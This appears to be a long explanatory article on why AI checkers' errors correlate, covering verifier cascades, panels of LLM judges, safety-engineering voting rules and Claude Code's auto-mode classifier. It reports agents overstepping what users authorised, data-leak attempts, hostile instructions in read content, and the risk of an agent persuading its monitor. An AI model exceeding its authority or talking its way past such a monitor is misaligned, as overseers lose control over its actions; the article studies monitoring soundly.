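| Contact | One sees that the other has approved the refund and goes along with it |

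An exact copy of a program has every bug of the original, so running it as a second check adds nothing. Models from different companies have different weights, but they may have learned from much of the same text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarises an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of over 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

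This figure leaves out how often two models both get the same question wrong, so it isn't *D*. But it is a reason for caution about treating agreement between models as a sign that they are right. Kim and colleagues also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were more highly correlated, so a buyer who picks the two best models may get a less independent pair than expected.

### A fresh session or a different model

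A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation shares everything with the producer, including the reasoning that led to any error. Tsui (2025) found that language models miss errors in their own output but catch the same errors in work presented as someone else's. If so, a simple remedy would be to show the model the work in a new session, without the earlier conversation.

Song tested this remedy, and also tried a different model as the reviewer, on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A new session alone made almost no difference. Claude caught about 27% of the errors per review in a fresh session and 28% in the conversation where it had produced the work. This is hard to reconcile with Tsui's result. Song explicitly told Claude to review the work in both cases, which may be enough to make a model look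 critically at its own work. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the conversation history wasn't the only difference between the two cases.

A different model did help, at least in combination. One fresh Claude review and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews caught 64 (42.7%). But the GPT-5.4 review alone also caught 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, a statistically insignificant difference. Song therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a better one. A different but weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught only 20% of the errors per review.

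The mixed pair was not independent either. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. That makes *D* about 1.2, which is low compared with many of the figures above, but *D* can't be high when both reviewers miss more than half of the errors. Here it could have reached only 1.6, even if Claude had missed every error that GPT-5.4 missed.

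Song acknowledges that the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, and discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to planted errors. The program relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in one of the main runs were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found. The mixed pair also scored higher in other combinations of the same runs, with 45% to 57% against 30% to 43% for two Claude reviews. The finding that the mixed pair did better is therefore more believable than the reported size of its advantage.

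### Contact between checkers

Independent checkers can lose their independence by seeing each other's verdicts. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, an AI worker, verifier and director handled the same material in turn. The verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions, and they only confirmed them. An organization can avoid this with fairly little effort by having each checker record its verdict before it sees anyone else's.

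### Two models, one bad source

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of using a different model from the effect of using different evidence. In its simulated systems, an AI agent proposes a change, such as restarting a job or altering a database, and two model checks must both approve it. Suppose someone has withdrawn permission for the change, but a stale copy of the records still shows the permission. Two models that read this copy can both approve the change, however different they are, while a check that reads a separately updated copy can discover the withdrawal.

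The experiment used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

| | Both checks read the same source | One check reads a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A separate source helped much more than a different model. Reading the shared source, Phi-4-mini alone approved 63.6% of unsafe proposals and Qwen3-4B alone approved 75.0%. If their errors were independent, about 48% of unsafe proposals would have passed both checks, but 62.9% did. Qwen3-4B approved nearly every unsafe proposal that Phi-4-mini approved.

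These results also suggest that the separate source helped mainly because it was better, and only slightly because the two checkers read different sources. Phi-4-mini approved 25.4% of unsafe proposals when it read that source alone, and adding Qwen3-4B on the shared source lowered this only to 22.9%. Phi-4-mini also rejected 63% of the safe proposals when it read the separate source, so it may have approved few unsafe ones partly because it rejected most proposals.

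A separate source helps only if it is sound and the checker understands it. When all the sources were stale, two different models with separate sources approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. In a further test on financial questions, Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, so the correct table didn't help.

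Checks that use separate evidence can also fail together if they all run before the data changes. Zheng and colleagues ran 36 live trials in which another program could change the data between the last check and the agent's action. Every arrangement that relied only on model checks let through the same 12 unsafe changes. No unsafe changes got through, in these trials or the other 180, when every condition was rechecked inside the database operation that made the change.

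### When the specification is missing or wrong

CrowdStrike's faulty definitions file shows the harm a wrong specification can do, and having no written specification can be just as bad. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular if nobody has written down what the code should do, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Using a different model to review the code doesn't solve this if neither model has access to the rule the code should follow.

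In a small experiment, Zietsman had four AI reviewers check a faulty function for validating the order of medical diagnosis codes. Under the coding rules, an external cause of injury cannot be the main diagnosis. Each reviewer examined the function five times, and none of the 20 reviews caught the violation, but a test based on the rule did. On a function for aircraft fuel reserves, all five of Claude's reviews described the wrong figures as the official ones, while Gemini's reviews caught the error every time. A different model can therefore supply a missing rule, but only if it happens to have learned that rule.

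The experiment had only five functions, each with a planted bug that the tests targeted, so the tests' perfect score is weak evidence for tests in general. The reviewers' 20 misses are more informative, although two of the four reviewers used models from the same family.

A written specification gives a reviewer something outside the code to check against, but an error in it can mislead every reviewer at once. Bishop describes an experiment with three separately written reactor-protection programs in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of these 12, so specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained. Separate programs are most likely to share faults of this kind, so testing can make each program more reliable while raising *D* between them.

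## How much does each further checker add?

Suppose the refund shop uses several checkers in a row that each miss 30% of bad refunds, and pays only if all of them approve. If their misses are independent, two checkers both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the bad refunds, and five all miss 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Under that assumption, the shop could build a very reliable system from mediocre checkers and work out in advance how many it needs.

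Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same idea in odds. Each gate multiplies the odds that an approved decision is good by a fixed ratio, which is the chance that the gate passes a good decision divided by the chance that it passes a bad one. For a gate that misses 30% of bad refunds and never stops a good one, the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If half of all proposals are good, the odds start at 1 to 1 and reach about 411 to 1 after five such gates. The rule is exact for one gate, but for five it holds only if each gate's errors are unrelated to those of earlier gates, a condition that separately built checkers rarely meet.

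### Two checkers

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, replaces the fixed 30% with a miss rate that differs from case to case. Write α for the probability that a checker passes a particular bad decision, and ᾱ for the average of α over all the producer's bad decisions. Han assumes that the checkers are alike, so that a given case has the same α for each of them, and that their verdicts on that case are otherwise independent. The chance that two checkers both miss a bad decision then has the same form as the one Eckhardt and Lee derived for pairs of programs:

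P(both miss) = E[α²] = ᾱ² + Var(α).

Han converts the variance into a correlation between two checkers' verdicts on bad decisions:

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)).

This is 0 if every bad decision is equally hard to catch, and 1 if each one fools either every checker or none. Putting it into the first formula gives

P(both miss) = ᾱ² + ρᾱ(1 − ᾱ).

With an average miss rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, the share of bad refunds that get past both checkers is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.153, or 15.3%. It would be 9% if their misses were independent.

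A mix of easy and hard cases produces almost the same figure. Suppose half of bad refunds are easy to catch and half are hard, and a checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. Two such checkers would both miss 0.25% of the easy ones and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 15.25% overall.

### Later checkers get the hardest cases

For *k* checkers in a row, the share of bad decisions that gets past all of them is the average of α^*k*, which Han calls *m_k*. To calculate it for more than two, Han has to choose a shape for the spread of α, and mostly uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. An average of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 correspond to *a* = 0.7 and *b* ≈ 1.63. The formula for *m_k* is then a simple product:

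*m_k* = *a*/(*a*+*b*) × (*a*+1)/(*a*+*b*+1) × … × (*a*+*k*−1)/(*a*+*b*+*k*−1).

Each factor is the miss rate of one checker on the cases that reach it. The first checker misses 30%, the second 51%, the third 62%, the fifth 74% and the tenth 86%. The checkers are equally good, but the earlier ones catch most of the easy cases, so the later ones miss a larger share of what remains. Of 1,000 bad refunds, the first checker catches 700 and passes 300. The second catches 147 of those 300. Only 66 reach the fifth checker, mostly ones that checkers of this kind tend to mistake for good refunds, and it catches 17 of them.

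Han reports the results as the share of approved decisions that are wrong, assuming that half of all proposals are bad and that no checker stops a good one. With *p* for the share of proposals that are good, the share of approved decisions that are good is

*r_k* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m_k*),

and the failure rate is 1 − *r_k*.

| Checkers | Bad decisions that pass all, if independent | The same, at correlation 0.3 | Failure rate, if independent | Failure rate, at correlation 0.3 |
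|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With five checkers, the failure rate is 4.7%, about 20 times the rate the shop would expect if the checkers were independent. With ten, it is about 3,000 times the expected rate. The shop could not discover this gap by studying one checker, because both calculations give the same failure rate for a single checker.

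### Why failures fall so slowly

The chance that any single bad refund gets past *k* checkers is α^*k*, which falls exponentially as the shop adds checkers. The average over all bad refunds falls more slowly because cases with α close to 1 come to dominate it. The bad refunds that get past *k* checkers are mostly ones that a single checker catches less than about one time in *k*. If such cases thin out smoothly as α approaches 1, the share of bad refunds that get through falls roughly as *k*^(−*b*), where *b* is larger when nearly undetectable errors are rarer.

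In the example, *b* is about 1.63, so when there are already many checkers, doubling their number cuts misses by a factor of about three. If the checkers were independent, going from five to ten would cut misses by a factor of 411. To let through only 1 bad refund in 1,000, the shop would need six independent checkers or about 65 correlated ones.

The power law depends on this smooth thinning out as well as on correlation. If the hardest bad refunds have an α of 55%, as in the mixture of easy and hard ones, misses eventually fall exponentially again, but at the slower rate of the hard half.

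### Errors that every checker misses

It is also possible that some bad decisions get past every checker of a given kind, every time. This is a *blind spot* in its purest form. If these make up a share *w* of the producer's errors, *m_k* can never fall below *w*, and the share of approved decisions that are good can never rise above

*r*_∞ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

If half of proposals are good and the blind spot covers 10% of the bad ones, the share of accepted proposals that are good can't exceed 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. The *Odds Law* gives the same limit in terms of odds. However many gates there are, together they can multiply the odds that a proposal is good by at most 1/*w*, where *w* is the fraction of bad proposals in the blind spot. Here that is a factor of 10.

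Checkers whose errors are only moderately correlated can easily share a blind spot. The table below shows three possible patterns of error, all with an average miss rate of 30% and a correlation of about 0.3. In the last column, all the checkers miss the same 11.4% of bad decisions, and each misses 21% of the rest.

| Checkers | Half easy (5%), half hard (55%) | Han's smooth spread | A blind spot of 11.4% |
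|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 1.8% | 11.4% |

Testing only pairs of checkers could not distinguish these situations, but ten checkers would let through about 90 times as many bad decisions in the last as in the first. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that, for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together.

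Chen also has data from 67 real models. On a set of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, all of them got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicts 2.1%, or about seven problems. The gap was absent for pairs of models and grew as Chen added more, as one would expect if some problems are too hard for all of them. But 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make all 67 models look wrong.

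The format of the questions mattered a lot. When Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, all the models failed on 10 of 79 such questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess right. These models were answering questions, not checking decisions, so these figures don't estimate a checker's blind spot, but they make it hard to believe that a large enough collection of models has no blind spot.

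### How far to trust the theory

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one test, a program simulated eight verdicts on each of thousands of errors, and Han used them to predict how reliable rows of checkers of different lengths would be. For five checkers, the prediction was 95.4% and the true figure 95.3%, while the calculation that assumes independence gave 99.8%. The five-checker figure can be estimated directly from eight verdicts per error, so this match is weak evidence for the method. The predictions also stayed close to the truth for up to 25 checkers, but the simulated errors followed the kind of curve that the theory assumes. The tests show that the estimation method works if real errors follow such a curve, but not whether they do.

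The method takes fairly little work to try. An organisation collects its producer's own errors, gets two verdicts on each, and calculates ρ from how often both verdicts are wrong. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274. Finding the ceiling is much harder. With five verdicts per error, Han could hardly distinguish a case where 10% of errors always pass from one where those errors pass 97% of the time, even though the ceilings are 91% and 100%. With fifty verdicts per error, the difference was clear. The distinction matters little for a row of ten checkers, because an error that passes each checker 97% of the time gets past all ten 74% of the time.

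Han assumes that all the checkers are alike, which best fits repeated runs of one model. Checkers from different model families would each have their own α for the same case. Han also analyses gates that sometimes stop good decisions, and adding more of these gates can do harm.

### Another checker, a different one or a better one?

In the example above, the fifth checker catches 17 of every 1,000 bad refunds, so Han's conclusion that adding gates "buys almost nothing" once the correlation is large seems too strong. If the checkers were independent, the fifth would catch only about 6, because the first four would let so few through. Correlation makes the whole row of checkers much worse than the shop expects, but the next checker can still be worth its cost when a bad payment is expensive. Han's own formula reflects this, since the most economical number of gates rises as a power of the value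 at stake under correlation, but only as a logarithm under independence.

Adding a checker with different weaknesses would usually help more than adding another from the same family. If two checkers from the correlated family were joined by a third that also had a 30% miss rate but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, the three together would miss 0.153 × 0.3, or 4.6%, of bad refunds. Five checkers from the correlated family would miss slightly more.

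Replacing the checker with a stronger one can help as much as adding more checkers. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), several OpenAI models judged another model's answers to hard mathematics problems without seeing the correct ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. A single checker with a 5% miss rate does about as well as five correlated ones that each miss 30%. However, GPT-4.1 must also have rejected some correct answers, since it sent back 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

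Rajput and colleagues also found that a checker's miss rate depends heavily on the producer. On school mathematics, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a related model with 14 billion. (They call this rate the verifier's "blind spot", but it is the average miss rate ᾱ, not the share of errors that always get through.) The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. Upgrading the producer can therefore invalidate earlier estimates of what each checker adds.

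### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels of models that vote provide the most direct measurement of what each extra model adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the same 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each question had been labeled by 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label.

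Kohli summarises the overlap in the judges' errors as an *effective number* of votes, using a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges make errors with variance *v* and an average correlation of φ̄ between pairs, the variance of their average error is (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄). For *n* independent judges it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄).

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

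9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96 on average. If more judges with the same correlation joined the panel, the number would approach 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and never pass it.

To measure how much this overlap weakens the majority vote, Kohli simulated judges who had the same error patterns as the real ones but voted independently, then compared the two groups' majority votes.

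| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other two. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because the best judge can be identified only after the answers are marked, and it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An organisation with no marked answers might pick an average judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel.

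Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. All nine were also wrong on another 22 items, but didn't all give the same wrong answer. That makes 51 items on which every judge was wrong, about as many as 2.6 independent judges with the same average error rate would produce. This number of judges is higher than 2.18 because the formula behind 2.18 describes how errors average out in a vote, while a row of gates depends on how often every checker is wrong at once. It would also be a mistake to put Kohli's correlation of 0.391 into Han's formulas, because it covers all items, whereas Han's ρ covers only bad decisions.

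### Do ambiguous questions explain it?

One objection is that many of these questions have no clear answer. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, and nine models all choose the second, their answer is as much a shared opinion as a shared error. Of the 51 MNLI items on which every judge was wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer.

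Ambiguity probably inflates the count of shared errors, but it can't be the main reason for the low effective number. Kohli found that the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and each item has a fixed correct answer. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on that test, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

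A more serious limitation is that newer models have replaced most of those Kohli tested. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three datasets with 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The whole panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, less in each case than Kohli's panel of nine. By the formula, the average correlation on MNLI was about 0.49, compared with Kohli's 0.39. The larger panel contained several models from the same companies, which may explain some of the increase, but perhaps not much, because Kohli found that models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families.

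Li and colleagues also show that the effective number depends on what the panel is for. The same 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels when judged by how closely the panel's mix of labels matched the mix that people gave. When judged by how varied their deviations from the human labels were, the figure was between 4.2 and 6.5. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, so a buyer should ask which measure was used.

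They had more success choosing members than adding them. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they looked for the best panel they could make by replacing at most two. On each dataset, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and made much more varied errors. They had replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked 15th or lower. However, they tested the new panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so the small gains in accuracy may not carry over to new cases.

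All of these tasks ask for one of a few fixed labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides some evidence from grading on a scale. No jury that took the median of several judges' scores clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of material. Code review and payment checks could still turn out differently, so "about two" may not hold everywhere.

### The beta factor in safety engineering

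Engineers who design shutdown valves and gas detectors use a rough method for the same problem. They assume that a fixed share of each component's failures, called the *beta factor* or β, comes from a common cause that disables all the similar components together. This splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, 2015).

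The same split works for the chance that a component fails when needed. If that chance is *q*, two components both fail with a probability of roughly

βq + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With *q* at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.1% plus 0.008%, or about 11 times the 0.01% that independence would give. A third component removes almost all of the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The beta factor is therefore a blind-spot model, in which adding components can't bring the joint failure rate below β*q*. In the blind-spot example above, each checker misses 30% of bad decisions and 11.4% get past every checker, so β is 11.4/30, or 38%.

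Engineers normally use much lower values. A checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues compared such assumptions with about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and found that engineers had planned for too few shared failures. They recommended values of 11% to 20% for equipment that an industry handbook had put at 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 dangerous hidden failures were part of common-cause events, and the recommended β rose from 5% to 12%.

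The method is crude. In the basic model, a common cause disables every component in the group or none, but real events often disable only some. Among 54 failures of level sensors, there were three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Three reasonable ways of estimating β from those records gave 13%, 18% and 24%. For large groups, the model can also be too pessimistic, because a fourth or fifth component may survive an event that disables two.

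There is no good reason to apply the offshore values to AI checkers. Valves often fail through their own wear, while two copies of a model have identical flaws from the start, so β for models could well be higher. Even a modest β would change the plans of an organisation that had assumed independence. With a β of 10%, the two gates that each miss 1 bad refund in 32 would together miss about 1 in 255, rather than 1 in 1,000. A third gate of the same kind would reduce that to about 1 in 318, and adding more could not reduce the rate below 1 in 320.

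## How should several verdicts become one decision?

Until now, the refund shop has paid only if every checker approved, which gives each checker a veto. It could instead refuse a refund only when all its checkers object, follow the majority, or send disagreements to a person. With the same checkers, these rules produce very different numbers of false accepts and false rejects.

### Four rules for the same checkers

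Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of bad refunds and wrongly stop 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent for both kinds of refund. If either checker can block a refund, the shop pays the 9% of bad refunds that both miss, as before. But it also stops any good refund that at least one checker rejects, which is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of good refunds. If both must object to block a refund, the shop pays any bad refund that at least one checker misses, which is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of bad refunds, but it stops only 0.05², or 0.25%, of good ones.

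A majority vote needs a third checker. If it is as good as the others and independent of them, the shop pays a bad refund when at least two of the three miss it, which happens for 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of bad refunds. By the same calculation, the shop refuses 0.7% of good refunds.

Under the fourth rule, the shop follows the two checkers when they agree and asks a person when they don't. They disagree on 42% of bad refunds and 9.5% of good ones. If the person approves a share *h* of the disputed bad refunds and stops a share *g* of the disputed good ones, the shop pays 9% + 42% × *h* of bad refunds and stops 0.25% + 9.5% × *g* of good ones.

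| Rule | Engineers' notation | Bad refunds paid | Good refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1oo1 | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two may block | 1oo2 | 9% | 9.75% |
| Both must object to block | 2oo2 | 51% | 0.25% |
| Majority of three | 2oo3 | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Escalate disagreements to a person who is always right | none | 9% | 0.25% |

Escalation looks best only because the table's figures are for a person who makes no mistakes. If the person approves every disputed refund, escalation has the same result as requiring both checkers to object, and refusing them all is the same as letting either checker block. If a third checker of the same kind settles the disputes, the result is a majority vote of all three. A shop that wants a majority vote therefore needs to run the third checker only when the first two disagree.

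The choice between the two simplest rules depends on what each error costs and how common bad refunds are. If 50 of 1,000 refunds are bad, letting either checker block a refund prevents 21 more bad payments a month than requiring both to block it, but turns away about 90 more honest customers. Letting either checker block is worthwhile if a bad payment costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If only 5 of 1,000 refunds are bad, a bad payment would have to cost about 45 times as much.

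### How safety engineers write the rules

The M-out-of-N notation comes from systems that shut down a plant when sensors detect danger. In the standards, an M-out-of-N system has N channels, any M of which are enough to trigger the safety function (Torres-Echeverria, 2009, *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems*). The votes are to shut down, so 1oo2 means that either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown. A software team that counts votes to approve would call the same rule "two out of two", and could easily build the wrong gate if it overlooked the difference.

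Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives a way to compare arrangements by how many faulty channels each can tolerate. A *k*-out-of-*n* system still works if up to *n* − *k* channels fail to react to real danger, and it avoids a false shutdown if up to *k* − 1 channels react when there is no danger. So 1oo2 can tolerate one missed detection but no false alarms, 2oo2 can tolerate one false alarm but no missed detections, and 2oo3 can tolerate one of either. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) explains that engineers choose by weighing the safety they need against the rate and cost of false shutdowns.

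A false shutdown can be dangerous as well as expensive. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that restarting a plant carries its own risks, that operators lose confidence in a system that keeps raising false alarms, and that an airbag that goes off while someone is driving is a hazard. A designer who gives every checker a veto is assuming that refusal is safe.

Correlation between the checkers affects these rules differently. If checkers A and B miss shares *a* and *b* of bad decisions, then

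misses when either may block = P(both miss)

misses when both must object = *a* + *b* − P(both miss).

The two miss rates always add up to *a* + *b*, which is 60% here. Shared misses raise the rate for a veto and lower it for a rule that requires both checks to object. With the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier examples, the veto's rate rises from 9% to 15.3% and the other rule's falls from 51% to 44.7%. Overlapping false alarms also reduce the number of good refunds that a veto stops.

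Two checkers that miss the same problems may not raise the same false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator, which can prevent a valve from closing (a miss) but can't make it close too early (a false alarm). They use separate common-cause fractions for the two kinds of failure, and anyone combining AI checkers would also need to measure the overlap in misses and the overlap in false alarms separately.

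### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on its user's behalf. By default, it used to ask the user before each such action, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides instead. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

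Auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a classifier check. The user can review those edits later. The classifier examines all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode also suspends any permission rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands could run unchecked.

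The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations for those actions. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent that has reasoned its way to a bad action could also persuade the classifier to allow it. It also removes the web pages, files and command results the agent has read, since these may contain hostile instructions. This limits the kind of contact between producer and checker that led Song's verifier and director to merely confirm earlier conclusions.

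Anthropic tested two alternatives. Showing the classifier everything made it worse at catching cases where the agent went too far. Showing it only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had clearly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

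Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts, but not the agent's account of them. According to Anthropic, the classifier can now see whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there, and whether there is any unsaved work before the agent runs a command that might discard it.

### Two stages that must both object

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it, which makes this a 2oo2 arrangement.

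Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the overeager cases, the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
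| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases.

Improving the second stage alone could not bring the miss rate below 6.6%, because that stage checks only what the first stage flags. That is why Anthropic made the first stage flag so readily. The two stages probably share many weaknesses, since they check the same material, but shared misses do less harm under this rule than they would in a series of checks that could each block on its own.

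The trade seems reasonable if overeager actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager, adding the second stage prevents about 809 false blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. A user who had been running the agent without any checks would gain a lot from the classifier. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command, and still recommends that people review risky changes to production systems themselves.

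False blocks also do less harm than they would in the refund shop. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and usually finds a safer way to continue. Auto mode escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, rather than when the two stages disagree. If it escalated every disagreement, users would have to review about 8% of harmless actions. They would also get a chance to stop about 10 of every 100 overeager actions, although many users might simply approve them.

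### What the person added

To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

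Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. So both caught 137 commands (143 − 6, or 937 − 800), and both missed the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
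| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of the 1,053 commands. If either the person or auto mode could block a command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person to every decision would have stopped six more. If both had to object, they would have caught only 137, or 13.0%.

The person added so little mainly because they missed 86% of dangerous commands, not because their errors were correlated with auto mode's. If the errors had been independent, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised detection only to about 90.5%. The dependency factor *D* is about 1.1, close to the value of 1 for independent errors, but a low *D* doesn't mean that a second check adds much.

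Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was changing the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, which may have made them careless. Their refusal rate also fell as sessions grew longer, as one would expect from tired reviewers. The study covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often people and auto mode would have stopped safe ones.

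People may still be useful as a last resort. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests to run commands, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People may well pay more attention to a few important questions than to a stream of routine ones. The study tested a person who sees every command, so it doesn't show how well a person would judge only the cases that a classifier marks as doubtful.

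Data from real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

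### When every checker leans the same way

Requiring every checker to approve lets any one of them block a decision, so it is the strictest rule. It is still weak when the checkers share a bias.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests this on a task that arises when companies check AI agents against regulations. Ordinary code can settle some conditions, such as whether a firm has kept its records for 24 months. Others need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. Rhodes asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Claude to decide which conditions code could settle. The dangerous mistake is to give code a condition that needs judgement, because the code will then certify something that nobody has assessed.

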